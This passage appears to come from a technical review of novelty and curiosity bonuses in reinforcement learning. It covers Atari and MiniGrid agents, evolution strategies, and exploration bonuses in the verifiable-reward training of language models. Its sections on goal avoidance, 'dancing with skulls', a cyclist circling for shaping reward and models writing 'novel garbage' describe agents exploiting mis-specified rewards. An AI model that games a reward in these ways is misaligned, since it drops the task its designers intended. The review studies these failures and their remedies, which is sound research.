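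Stanton and Clune came closer in an earlier experiment, which evolved networks of about 100 parameters to control robots in a maze with doors. Rewarding novelty within an episode produced better overall performance than novelty search did, and the robots became better at opening doors. Combining the two kinds of novelty worked better than episodic novelty alone. This agrees with Henaff and colleagues' finding that multiplying lifetime and episodic bonuses was more reliable than using either alone.

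The most surprising result came from Seaquest. The agent can visit almost every square of the grid within 700 frames, yet the bonus raised the median score from 1,791 to 3,443, and one run reached almost 80,000. Stanton and Clune suggest, but did not test, that visiting the whole screen teaches the agent to steer, which helps it dodge enemies and surface for air. If they are right, the bonus led the agent to learn a skill that stayed useful after it had collected most of the bonus in each game. In Ali Taïga and colleagues' experiment, a lifetime bonus based on pseudo-counts also helped on Seaquest with one density model, but scored below ε-greedy with another.

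### Skills that build on each other

A curious agent sometimes learns skills in a sensible order that nobody specified. In *Emergence of Structured Behaviors from Curiosity-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Haber, Mrowca and colleagues, 2018), the agent moves around a simulated room and can push or turn nearby objects in view. One network, the world model, predicts an action from what happened before and after it. A second network predicts how wrong the world model will be over the next 40 steps, and the agent favours actions with large predicted errors.

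With two objects in the room, the agent went through three stages. The world model first learned to recognise the agent's own movements, which then became boring. The agent next began to approach objects and play with them one at a time, and finally it gathered both and played with them together. With one object in the room, the agent spent 59% of its time playing with the object, compared with 0.4% for an agent that acted at random.

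An agent whose second network looked only 20 steps ahead learned to play with one object but never with both. Bringing the two objects together probably takes too long for the reward to fall within those 20 steps. A stepping stone therefore helps an agent only if the agent can foresee, or happens to encounter, what it leads to.

The order alone doesn't prove that each skill made the next one possible. The agent's own movements are easy to learn and always available, so it would probably learn them first even if they didn't help with objects. However, playing with two objects requires the ability to approach one. The world model also retained most of what it had learned earlier. When no object was nearby, it still recognised forward and backward movement 92.3% of the time, compared with 94.2% for a model trained only on random actions. But this is evidence about the world model's memory, not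 about the skills of a policy trained by gradient.

Policies can lose skills when the bonus runs out. Pathak and colleagues found this when their agent got stuck on Level 3 of *Super Mario Bros*. Stanton and Clune expect a related problem with lifetime bonuses. As the bonus for one part of an environment fades, the agent moves on and may forget the skill it learned there.

The MysteryPath results show that an agent can reach a state without being able to use what it finds there. Without the penalty, E3B raised GatedDeltaNet's success rate from 0.17 to 0.63, but the GRU's only from 0.14 to 0.18. A larger bonus didn't help the GRU. The network without memory did worse with E3B than without it, because an agent can't use a discovery about the path that it immediately forgets. Malegaonkar and colleagues therefore describe exploration and memory as complements. Bonuses can provide experience from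 which to learn a skill, but whether the agent learns and keeps it depends on the network and the rest of its training.

### Curiosity inside an evolution strategy

Le Tolguenec and colleagues made the most direct comparison between curiosity and novelty search. Their algorithm, Curiosity-ES, is an evolution strategy that scores each perturbed policy by its total ICM error over an episode. After each generation, the ICM trains on transitions sampled from the whole population. They compared Curiosity-ES with a version of NS-ES that had the same population and update rule but scored novelty by a descriptor of the final state.

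The experiments used three mazes and three robot tasks, in which agents had to catch a ball in a cup, turn an object with a finger, or move a box. Agents earned a reward only for reaching the goal, and a larger one for reaching it quickly. The comparison included MAP-Elites and CMA-ME, which save good policies for many different behaviours, and TD3, a gradient-based algorithm, with an ICM bonus. The table shows the number of tasks on which each method found any reward.

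| Method | Mazes | Robot tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-ES | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| NS-ES | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MAP-Elites | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| CMA-ME | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| TD3 with an ICM bonus | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Since Curiosity-ES and NS-ES differ mainly in how they score behaviour, the results suggest that a curiosity bonus can replace novelty within an evolutionary search, without a hand-chosen descriptor. When Le Tolguenec and colleagues made the NS-ES descriptor include the whole final state, which in the mazes contains distance readings in 32 directions, NS-ES explored less. But in a winding maze with repetitive sections, few Curiosity-ES policies ended in the middle, because the ICM could already predict what happened there.

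Besides measuring curiosity rather than novelty, Curiosity-ES counted every transition in an episode, while NS-ES considered only where the episode ended. A descriptor of the whole path might have closed some of the gap. The advantage in finding rewards also appeared in only one of six tasks. Until a policy found the goal, Curiosity-ES used random numbers for the task's share of the fitness, which had a weight of 0.8, so chance had a large influence on which policies ranked highest.

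TD3 did poorly in the mazes because the ICM learned faster than the agent explored, even after Le Tolguenec and colleagues slowed the ICM's training. This left the agent to explore by random actions. An evolution strategy explores more consistently, because a perturbed policy keeps its altered weights for a whole episode. After one lucky perturbation, a policy might take all 20 steps of a detour, whereas 20 random actions would each have to point the right way. But TD3 also differed from Curiosity-ES in its update rule, its use of past experience and the number of policies it tried, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered most.

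Curiosity-ES may also have found better starting points for further improvement. In all six environments, its policies became more efficient than those of NS-ES. In one maze, it found many similar policies around each successful one, while MAP-Elites and CMA-ME found only scattered examples. However, this comparison used the states the policies visited, not their parameters. Final-state novelty also does not reward a better route to the same place, which could explain why NS-ES stopped improving.

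The most relevant evidence for gradient training is Pathak and colleagues' experiment with *Super Mario Bros*. Agents first trained on Level 1 got further on a new level than agents that started from scratch, given equal training on the new level. Their parameters were evidently a useful starting point, but the experiment didn't compare curiosity with other ways of training on Level 1. A more direct test would train agents to the same score with and without a bonus, then measure how much further training each needs to learn the next skill.

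## Novelty bonuses in the training of language models

Most of the game-playing and robotic agents described so far began with random weights and had to learn every skill. A language model starts reinforcement learning after training on a vast amount of text, and it can often already solve a hard problem in a small share of its attempts. A novelty bonus could therefore lead the model to solutions it would otherwise never produce, or it could stop training from discarding rare solutions the model already had.

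The usual setting is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program marks the model's answers right or wrong and a method such as GRPO uses these marks as the reward. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and an episode is a complete answer. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that the environment has no randomness, since each token is just appended to the text. Any variety in the answers to a prompt therefore has to come from the model.

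### Sharpening and discovery

Researchers measure this variety with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent answers is right. If the model solves a problem with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In practice, p is unknown, so researchers sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random subset of k answers includes a correct one, which is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). They then average this chance over all the problems.

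Suppose a model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and a second in 2%. Its average pass@1 is 26% and its average pass@256 is over 99%. If training raises the first rate to 95% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 47.5% but pass@256 falls to 50%. A rise in pass@1 with a fall in pass@k at large k therefore suggests sharpening, meaning that training concentrated probability on familiar solutions instead of finding new ones.

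Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on olympiad-level mathematics. GRPO raised pass@1 from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%. The drop is no larger than the variation between runs, but pass@256 did not improve even though pass@1 more than doubled.

The losses were concentrated on problems that the original (base) model solved in less than one attempt in ten but had a fair chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight answers contain no correct one. Such a group produces no update, so it doesn't directly make the rare solution less likely. But updates on easier problems change the same weights and make the model's answers less varied, so the rare solution may disappear before training has reinforced it. Zhou inferred this process from the finished models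 and did not observe it during training.

The simplest countermeasure is an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for keeping its choices random. In a single run, it raised pass@256 to 70.8% but lowered pass@1 to 22.9%. Zhou's algorithm did better on both measures without rewarding variety, reaching 73.0% and 29.0%. It applied GRPO only to problems that the base model had solved at least once in eight attempts, and on the rest it penalised the model for moving away from the base model. A method can therefore raise pass@256 without exploring, by preserving what the base model could already do.

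### Rewarding improbable answers

In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried to count answers by converting each one to a vector and hashing it, much as Tang and colleagues had done with game screens. But most answers fell into the same or neighbouring cells.

They turned instead to the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words. For an answer with tokens o_1 to o_T to a question q, the bonus is

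B = −(1/T) Σ_t log π(o_t | q, o_1, …, o_{t−1})

If the model gave every token a probability of 0.9, B is 0.11, and if it gave every token 0.5, B is 0.69. The bonus needs no memory of earlier answers, because B falls as training makes an answer more probable. The total reward is

r + ω · min(|r|/κ, αB)

where r is the task reward, α scales the bonus, κ caps it at a fraction of the task reward, and ω is a weight that shrinks during training. Take κ = 2 and α = ω = 1, with a task reward of 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. A right answer then earns 1.11 if it was probable and 1.5 if it was improbable, while a wrong answer earns −0.89 or −0.5. Confident mistakes get the lowest reward, and no wrong answer can overtake a right one.

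Dai and colleagues also built a version for PPO. In it, the network that predicts the return has several outputs, each trained on a different part of the data, and the bonus is the standard deviation of their predictions. This bonus resembles the disagreement bonus for forward models, and Dai and colleagues prove that it estimates the elliptical bonus under simplifying assumptions.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on four benchmarks. The average score rose from 48.2 to 50.6 when they added the improbability bonus to GRPO, and from 46.5 to 48.6 when they used 16 outputs in PPO. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition, the improbability bonus raised pass@16 from 41.9% to 48.5%. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so this gain amounts to two problems. Also, k = 16 is too small to show whether the trained model can solve problems that the base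 model could not.

The bonus helped only when its weight decreased during training. With a constant weight, the average stayed at 48.2. The best schedule kept the weight high at first, then cut it abruptly. The bonus also kept the model's confidence informative, because right answers remained more probable than wrong ones. Under plain GRPO, this gap disappeared during training.

### Rewarding choices at uncertain points

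Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, adjust the reward for individual tokens instead of whole answers. Their measure is the entropy of the model's choice of next token, summed over every token v in its vocabulary:

H_t = −Σ_v π(v) log π(v)

The entropy is 0 when the model is certain of the next token and 0.69 when it is split evenly between two. Cheng and colleagues found that entropy was higher at words that steer an argument, such as "however", in sentences where the model checks its work, and in sentences unlike anything the base model wrote.

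The weight on each token's update, its return relative to the baseline, is called the advantage, A_t. Cheng and colleagues replace it with

A_t + min(αH_t, |A_t|/κ)

The experiments use a κ of 2, and an α of 0.4 for GRPO. For a token chosen between two equally likely options, an advantage of 1 becomes 1.28 and an advantage of −1 becomes −0.72. The extra term therefore reinforces successful choices at uncertain points more strongly and penalizes unsuccessful ones less. The cap keeps it from making a negative advantage positive.

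The algorithm treats H_t as a fixed number when it calculates the gradient, so the method doesn't reward the model for staying uncertain, despite its name. The larger update makes the successful choice more probable, which lowers the entropy. After 2,000 steps, the entropy was 0.17 with the extra term and 0.34 without it. The model trained with the term also wrote longer answers, without repeating itself more.

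The table gives pass@256 in percent, where one problem is worth 3.3 points.

| Model | Test | Base model | GRPO | GRPO with entropy term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | AIME 2025 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AIME 2024 | 66.7 | 46.7 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2025 | 50.7 | 57.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | 70.0 | 83.3 | 80.0 |

Cheng and colleagues see the 2025 results as a sign that the method can exceed the base model's limits. For the general model, the evidence is a single extra problem solved, and on the 2024 test the model scored ten points below its base. The mathematical model exceeded its base by a wide margin on both tests, but it also did so when trained with plain GRPO.

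### Novelty in the hidden states

A model can express one idea in different words, so the probability of a text is a crude guide to whether its content is new. Tuyls and colleagues compare answers by the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes while processing text. They average the last layer's vectors over the answer, compress the result to 512 numbers and use these to calculate the elliptical bonus, which they add to the reward with a weight of β. In training, they compare each answer only with the others in its group. The bonus therefore rewards variety within a group, and the same set of answers can receive it again the next time the problem comes up.

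They first tested the measure without any training. A frozen model wrote many answers to each problem, and the algorithm picked a varied subset for checking. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, it found a correct answer over 50% more efficiently than random picking on four benchmarks. The gain was largest on hard problems. Weak models benefited little or did worse, presumably because their hidden states are less informative. The frozen model had already written every correct answer in this test, so the gain came entirely from better search.

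The training experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On the 2024 AIME, the model trained with the bonus did as well with 80 attempts as the GRPO model did with 256. With many attempts, the GRPO model did worse than the base model, and the bonus prevented this. Answers from the model trained with the bonus were also less probable under the base model than the base model's own answers, whereas the GRPO model's answers were more probable. This is evidence against pure sharpening, but the base model could still produce improbable answers, and such answers aren't necessarily good.

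### Improbable text that is merely bad

Language models have their own version of the noisy television problem. Almost every string of random words is new and improbable, and there are far too many for the bonus to wear off. The model also writes the text itself, so it can always produce more of these strings. Yang and colleagues warn that a model can raise a token-level novelty score by writing incoherently. Measuring novelty in hidden states doesn't fully solve the problem. When Tuyls and colleagues increased the randomness of sampling, picking varied answers no longer helped, and they suspect that incoherent answers looked novel in the hidden states.

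A cap like the one in CDE offers less protection than it seems to, because GRPO usually divides the advantages in a group by their standard deviation. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong, and the bonus gives four of them a reward of −0.9 and the other four −0.8. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if the first four had been wrong and the other four right. *ExTra* (2026) avoids this distortion by adding its novelty reward after the division.

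*ExTra* and *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) also give the bonus only to correct answers. The second paper measures how improbable an answer is under a frozen copy of the starting model. On a set of hard olympiad problems, pass@32 was 23% before training, 29% after ordinary training and 36% after training with its bonus. Because the copy is frozen, the standard of novelty doesn't drift, but a solution keeps receiving the bonus after the model has learned it.

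Restricting the bonus to correct answers removes the reward for nonsense, but it also removes the bonus on problems where every answer in the group is wrong, which are the ones where the model most needs to explore. The bonus can make the model favour an unusual proof over a common one, but it can't guide the model towards its first correct proof, except through what it learns on other problems. According to Yang and colleagues, a method called i-MENTOR rewards novelty only in wrong answers, which provides a signal on unsolved problems but brings back the risk of rewarding nonsense. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead uses an error like RND's to penalise unfamiliar answers when choosing the best of several.

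### Exploring with a separate model

Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, argue that a novelty bonus is especially risky for a language model because the reward covers so little of what the model knows. A model could forget most of Wikipedia and still earn full marks in mathematics. If exploration damages its other knowledge, the reward neither reveals the damage nor repairs it. Their method, Exploration-Distillation (ExpDis), therefore gives the bonus to a model that nobody will use afterwards. One round has three steps:

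1. Train a copy of the base model, the explorer, with a novelty bonus.
2. Collect its answers and keep only those that are correct, end within the length limit and contain no repetition loops. From these, keep the shortest answer to each problem, up to 500 in total.
3. Train a second copy of the base model, the student, to imitate these answers. Then continue with ordinary reinforcement learning, where only correctness counts.

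The explorer trains with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, and its reward is

r = r_correct + λ · r_novelty · [1 if correct, else 0] + r_length

Here r_correct is 1 or −1, and r_length is a penalty of up to 1 for answers that approach the length limit. When Punjwani and Goldblum also gave the bonus to wrong answers, training became unstable because the model could earn it by producing what they call "novel garbage".

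The novelty term is an RND error averaged over three layers, a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model:

r_novelty = (1/3) Σ_ℓ ‖f*_ℓ(h_ℓ) − f_ℓ(h_ℓ)‖ / √d

For each layer ℓ, h_ℓ is the hidden state averaged over the answer, f*_ℓ and f_ℓ are the target and predictor networks, and d is the number of outputs (512). Using several layers gave a cleaner signal than using the last layer alone.

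The student receives only the explorer's text, not its weights or its bonus. The filter keeps the shortest correct answer to each problem, so it does not select for novelty. Exploration can therefore help the student only if the explorer solves more problems or produces a wider range of short solutions.

Punjwani and Goldblum tested two Qwen3 models and Ministral-3-3B. Each method had 300 updates. ExpDis used 200 for exploring and 100 for the student. The full version spread these updates over several explorers and rounds, with λ falling from 0.75 to 0.25. The table gives pass@1 and pass@64, in percent, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

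| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 43.4 / 73.8 | 61.1 / 79.9 | 28.0 / 56.5 |
| DAPO | 45.6 / 74.6 | 62.6 / 81.1 | 29.6 / 60.1 |
| DAPO, four times as many updates | 47.3 / 76.2 | 63.6 / 82.8 | 30.9 / 62.4 |
| DAPO with the bonus added to the reward | 45.1 / 74.4 | 62.2 / 80.8 | 29.2 / 59.2 |
| ExpDis, one round | 48.9 / 77.8 | 64.7 / 84.5 | 32.2 / 64.6 |
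| ExpDis, full version | 51.8 / 83.0 | 66.5 / 87.6 | 34.8 / 72.6 |

Adding the bonus directly to the reward made the answers more varied but slightly lowered scores at both k = 1 and k = 64. It also lowered scores on tests of general knowledge, logic and instruction-following modestly below the base model's, a drop that ExpDis avoided. Separating the explorer from the student also allowed much stronger exploration. At λ = 2, the explorer based on Qwen3-1.7B gave almost 24 different final answers to a typical AIME problem, compared with 8 from its student, and the student still outperformed the base model. The best weight was about 0.5, however, so a bad explorer can still do the student some harm.

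Both halves of the student's training seem to matter. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-1.7B scored 50.1% with DAPO and 52.8% with one round of ExpDis. Removing either the filter or the final reinforcement learning lowered the ExpDis score to 49.8%. The choice of bonus mattered less. Replacing RND with an elliptical bonus or the distance to the nearest earlier answers lowered the average score by at most 1.6 points, and both variants beat DAPO.

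These results make a good case for keeping the bonus away from the final model, but they don't show how much the bonus contributes. Training a model on its own filtered answers is an old technique that can help without a novelty reward. The natural control would be the same procedure with λ = 0, but the tables cover only weights from 0.25 to 2. The student's reinforcement learning also used a learning rate one fifth of the DAPO baseline's, which may have helped preserve the student's general knowledge.

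### Solutions beyond repeated sampling

A language model gives practically every text some probability, so with unlimited attempts the base model would eventually write any solution. Whether a trained model has gone beyond its base therefore depends on how many attempts the base model gets. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes that training has expanded a model's abilities if the trained model can solve problems that the base model did not solve with the same large number of samples.

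By that standard, ExpDis provides the strongest evidence for expansion. Its 4B student solved more with 8 attempts (81.8%) than the base model did with 64 (79.9%). Lucky guesses probably don't explain such gains, because the 1.7B student gave only slightly more distinct final answers per AIME problem than its base model did (9.4 compared with 8.9). But the base models were still improving at k = 64. Doubling the attempts from 32 to 64 raised the 1.7B base model's score by 3.2 points. If each further doubling added as much, it would match its student's 83.0% after about 500 attempts. That is far more attempts than the student needs, but still feasible.

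Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, found that training without a novelty bonus somewhat expanded the range of questions a model could solve. Their model answered questions by searching a small collection of texts, and some questions needed a second search that depended on the first, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the base model solved 77 and the model trained with GRPO solved 81, gaining five and losing one. On those five, the base model usually found the first fact but failed to use it properly in the second search.

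They also tried a bonus for retrieving a set of texts that no other attempt in the training batch had retrieved. The model trained with it solved four questions that the base model hadn't and failed three that the base model had solved, a worse result than with plain GRPO. With so few questions, the difference may be due to chance. A question that the base model solves 1% of the time has a 53% chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts, so the base model could probably already solve some of the newly solved questions occasionally.

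The contrary evidence comes mainly from problems the base model almost never solves. Zhou found almost no new correct answers after training on problems that the base model would probably fail even with 256 attempts, whether or not the method protected rare solutions. That experiment used no novelty bonus, but a bonus given only to correct answers would face the same obstacle. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* concludes that such problems need some outside structure, such as a sequence of easier problems, before the model can learn from reward.

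Large values of k can also make the base model look better than it is. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the right one within 256 tries on about 23% of problems. Some of the solutions that seem to be lost in training may therefore have been lucky guesses. A more decisive test would give the base model thousands of attempts at each problem that only the bonus-trained model solves, and check the reasoning as well as the final answer. The bonuses are also hard to rank because, as Yang and colleagues note, nobody has compared the main ones on a shared benchmark.

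## What a bonus does to the finished policy

A bonus can help an agent find the goal but also discourage it from finishing. In many tasks, reaching the goal ends the episode and cuts off further bonuses, so the best policy for the mixed reward may be to keep exploring instead of completing the task.

### When avoiding the goal pays

Suppose the goal pays R and ends the episode, while every other step pays a bonus b that never shrinks. An agent next to the goal can collect R at once. If it stays away forever, it collects

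b + γb + γ²b + … = b / (1 − γ)

Staying away is better when this sum exceeds R, which gives the condition

b > (1 − γ)R

With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the threshold is a bonus of 0.01 per step. A bonus of 0.02 per step makes endless wandering worth 2, twice as much as the goal. Raising γ to 0.999, as a designer might do on a task with distant rewards, lowers the threshold to 0.001. The threshold doesn't depend on the agent's distance from the goal, because the agent earns the same bonuses on the way there as it would by wandering for the same number of steps.

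The same condition determines whether it is better to delay reaching the goal by one step, since waiting earns b but lowers the value of the goal by (1 − γ)R. If episodes have a time limit, the best policy is to wander until just before the limit and then go to the goal.

*Goal Hijacking*, a blog post, notes that a designer could in principle set the goal reward high enough to outweigh any bounded bonus. The designer would have to know how much bonus the environment can supply. A very large world with new places to visit at every step has the same effect as a noisy television.

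The calculation assumes that bonuses stop when the episode ends. In RND, the intrinsic return continues into the next game, so an agent that finishes an episode loses only the difference between the bonuses at its current location and the smaller ones near the start.

Bonuses that never fade do occur in practice. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* reports that the comparison agent with a forward-model bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms in Montezuma's Revenge. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so near the boundary the model could not predict which room would come next. That agent scored far less than PPO did without a bonus.

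### When the bonus shrinks

If the bonus falls with every visit, delaying the goal no longer increases the return once the bonus drops below (1 − γ)R. With the same γ and R, a bonus of 0.1/√n for the nth visit to a state reaches this threshold after 100 visits, and a bonus of 0.1/n after ten. A lifetime count crosses the threshold during training, at least in a small environment, after which the best policy is again to go straight to the goal. An episodic count resets every episode, so the best policy includes the same delay however long training lasts.

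Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* on the 8 × 8 DoorKey task, using an episodic bonus of β/n. An extra step on a square the agent has already visited n times earns β/(n + 1) but delays the goal, which lowers the return by about 1 − γ. With β = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, the bonus never makes up for the delay, because even the second visit earns only 0.0025 and the delay loses 0.01. With β = 0.02 and γ = 0.995, the second visit earns 0.01 and the third 0.0067, both more than the 0.005 lost to the delay. The trained agents needed about 37 steps to finish with the first settings and 60 with the second.

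A network may keep a habit such as lingering after the bonus is removed. The best policy has changed, but the weights change only through updates, which may be weak. With γ = 0.99, a delay of one step lowers the return by 1%, which is easily lost in batch noise. A policy that almost always lingers also rarely goes straight to the goal, so training has few direct episodes to reinforce. And if lingering doesn't lower the task return, no update discourages it.

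### Dancing with skulls

RND's designers saw this kind of lingering when they watched their agents play. Once an agent had collected all the task rewards it reliably could, it often settled into interacting with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. The designers called this "dancing with skulls" and noticed similar behaviour in Pitfall!.

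They suggest that dangerous states might remain novel because they are hard to reach and so rare in the agent's experience. In their record of one long episode, many of the bonus's peaks came when the agent narrowly escaped an enemy or lost a life, which fits this explanation.

The condition for avoiding the goal may also help explain this behaviour. When the agent expects no more task reward, R is close to zero, so even a tiny bonus is enough to keep it where it is. The agent also loses little by dying, because it has no task reward left to lose and its novelty return continues into the next game. The designers did not report how often the behaviour occurred or test whether further training without the bonus would remove it.

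### Rewards that cancel out

One way to prevent such distortions is to choose extra rewards that add up to the same total whatever the agent does. Potential-based shaping, introduced in the first section, does this by giving the agent γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′. Over an episode of N steps, each state's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except at the two ends:

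Σ_t γ^t [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0)

Suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent passes through states with potentials 1, 3, 2 and 0. At each step, its extra reward is γ times the next state's potential minus the current state's potential, which gives 1.7, −1.2 and −2. Discounted, these come to 1.7 − 1.08 − 1.62 = −1, which is minus the potential of the first state. The potentials in between cancel, as in any telescoping sum. Every other route from the same start to an end state with potential 0 therefore also gives −1, so the extra reward cannot change which route is best.

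*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) traces the theorem to an earlier failure. A simulated cyclist earned extra reward for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward on each lap. With a potential-based reward, the cyclist would lose as much riding away from the goal as it gained riding towards it.

The potential at the end of an episode must not depend on what the agent did, and designers usually set it to zero. Otherwise the term γ^N Φ(s_N) favours some endings over others.

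Training may still fail to find the best policy, as in the small maze. In table-based Q-learning, adding the shaping reward is equivalent to starting the table of values at the potential Φ instead of zero, so training time depends on how good a starting point Φ is. The effect of shaping is even less predictable with neural networks. Bahrpeyma cites an experiment by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to the potential, which should make no difference in theory, measurably changed how well shaping worked.

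Novelty doesn't fit the original theorem, because a state's novelty depends on the agent's history. A later version by Devlin and Kudenko allows the potential to change over time, as long as each step uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it enters. But if the potential depends on the agent's past experience, the result applies to an enlarged problem whose state includes that experience, and doesn't automatically carry over to the original task.

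### Taking the bonus back later

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, proposed a conversion for bonuses that depend on history. Their method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), pays the bonus F_t as usual until the last step of the episode and then deducts everything:

final deduction = Σ_{t=0}^{N−2} F_t / γ^(N−1−t)

Dividing by the powers of γ offsets the discounting of the later deduction. If an agent with γ = 0.9 earns bonuses of 1 and 0.5 in the first two steps of a three-step episode, the deduction is 1/0.81 + 0.5/0.9 = 1.79. Discounted to the start of the episode, this is 0.81 × 1.79 = 1.45, which equals the discounted sum of the bonuses, 1 + 0.9 × 0.5.

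*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* adds generalized reward matching (GRM), which allows the deduction to come earlier. Its simplest form deducts each bonus D steps after the agent receives it, or at the end of the episode if that comes first. Both methods keep the best policies unchanged if a bonus never depends on actions the agent takes after earning it. Visit counts, the ICM and RND meet this condition.

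With either method, the total bonus for an episode is zero whatever the agent does, so the bonus can help only until the agent learns to expect the deduction. A longer delay before the deduction keeps the bonus attractive for longer, but the agent also takes longer to unlearn what the bonus taught it.

The DoorKey experiment shows how much the details of the bonus matter. The table gives the average number of steps per episode at the end of training. "Centred" means the algorithm subtracts the average bonus at each step, so that the final deduction does not heavily penalize ending the episode.

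| Reward | β = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | β = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | β = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 35.9 | never learned | never learned |
| Ordinary bonus | 37.3 | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| PBIM, centred | 36.4 | 51.8 | 51.2 |
| PBIM, not centred | 37.1 | never learned | never learned |
| GRM, D = 10, centred | 36.8 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| GRM, D = 1, centred | 36.9 | 36.3 | 37.5 |
| GRM, D = 1, not centred | 36.2 | never learned | 35.7 |

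GRM removed most of the delay that the ordinary bonus caused. But the results in the PBIM and GRM rows range from nearly ideal to complete failure, even though all these rows have the same theoretical guarantee. PBIM without centring probably failed because reaching the goal triggered the whole deduction at once. Each figure appears to come from a single training run with 16 copies of the environment, so the table doesn't show how much the results vary between runs.

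### Fading or limiting the bonus

A simpler approach is to fade the bonus out. In policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), by Behboudian and colleagues, the weight of the bonus falls linearly to zero before training ends. From then on, the agent trains on the task reward alone, so the objective is the correct one. The method does not guarantee that the policy will unlearn the behavior it learned from the bonus in the time that remains. If the bonus fades before the agent has found the goal, the agent loses its incentive to explore.

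Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested PBIM, GRM and PIES on Montezuma's Revenge. None of them outperformed ordinary RND, although all three leave the best policy unchanged and RND does not. When the agent rarely finds reward, weakening the bonus can hurt performance more than the distortion it prevents. Their method, ADOPS, did outperform RND. It changes the bonus only when the bonus would alter which actions are best. ADOPS judges this from the agent's own estimates of future rewards, so in practice the protection depends on how accurate those estimates are.

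Chen, Hong and colleagues, in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022), turned the requirement into a constraint. Their method, extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimization (EIPO), looks for the policy with the highest mixed return among those that earn as much task reward as possible:

maximise J_mixed(π) subject to J_ext(π) = max J_ext

Nobody knows the maximum on the right in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy for the task reward and uses it as a stand-in. The first policy trains on

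(1 + α) · r_ext + r_int

If the first policy earns less task reward than the second, α rises and the bonus matters less. If it earns more, α falls. The two policies take turns collecting data and share the layers that process images.

Chen and colleagues first tested EIPO on a small map with a goal at the top and dots in a corridor at the bottom. The dots moved to random places before every episode, so they kept producing RND bonuses. Agents with an ordinary RND bonus earned less task reward than agents without one, and agents trained with EIPO earned the most.

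They then compared the methods on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game, and measured the probability that a run with one method would score higher than a run with another. Ordinary RND had a 49% chance of beating PPO without a bonus, a bonus that faded during training had a 57% chance, and EIPO had a 65% chance. On the games where RND helps most, EIPO scored about as well as RND, so it did not gain its advantage by giving up exploration.

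If EIPO's constraint held exactly, the policy would be optimal for the task. In practice, EIPO only compares two imperfect policies, and if neither has found the goal, both get zero task reward and the constraint has no effect. The explorer-and-student method for language models separates exploration from the final policy more strictly, because the final model never receives the bonus.

### How different are the finished policies?

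Most of these studies measure how much reward an agent earns and report little about how it behaves. Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) examined behaviour directly in *Minding Motivation*. They trained PPO agents on five MiniGrid maps with three bonuses: visit counts, the ICM, and a reward for acting randomly (maximum entropy). They also trained agents with a GRM version of each bonus and agents with no bonus, and ran every combination ten times.

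To compare finished policies, they ran the trained networks for 5,000 steps on each of ten versions of a map and counted how often the agent stood on each square. The policy divergence from the agent without a bonus is

(1/5000) Σ |visits with bonus − visits without bonus|

where the sum runs over all squares. It is 0 if both agents spend their time in the same places and 2 if they never visit the same square. Half the divergence is the share of its time that one agent would have to spend elsewhere to match the other. The table leaves out the fifth map, a 16 × 16 DoorKey, because most agents never learned it.

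| Bonus | DoorKey 8 × 8 | Empty room | FourRooms | RedBlueDoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit counts | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Visit counts with GRM | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Maximum entropy with GRM | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| ICM | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
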